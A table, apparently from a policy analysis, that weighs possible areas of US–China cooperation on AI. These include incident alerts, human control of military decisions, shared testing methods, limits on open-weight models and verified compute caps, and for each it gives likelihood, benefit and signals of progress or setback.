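| Incident alerts | Yes, and it already has in principle | Fewer accidents mistaken for attacks, if both sides report their own | Upwards: Beijing reports a Chinese agent before the victim finds it. Downwards: a serious alert goes unanswered |
| Human control of military decisions | Yes for a short list of strategic decisions; no for all weapons | Little beyond a shared norm, because nobody can check it | Both governments publish the same list of decisions reserved for people |
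| Exchange of testing methods | Probably | Better tests on both sides, but no limits | Upwards: both sides test the same model and compare results. Downwards: Beijing sends only diplomats and trade officials |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Yes for bioweapons and software repair; unlikely for user data | Real protection in a narrow area | Beijing asks for information on political exiles under the agreement |
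| Limits on dangerous open-weight models | Possibly, as a delay for the few models that fail a test; no to a general ban | A good deal, since publication is permanent and easy to see | Upwards: Chinese regulators hold back a leading model because of what it can do. Downwards: they approve one that their own testers have flagged |
| Verified limits on training or computing power | No, under present conditions | The most, if verification worked | Beijing lets foreign inspectors count the chips in one large data centre, or Washington passes a law that would bind its own laboratories to an equal cap |
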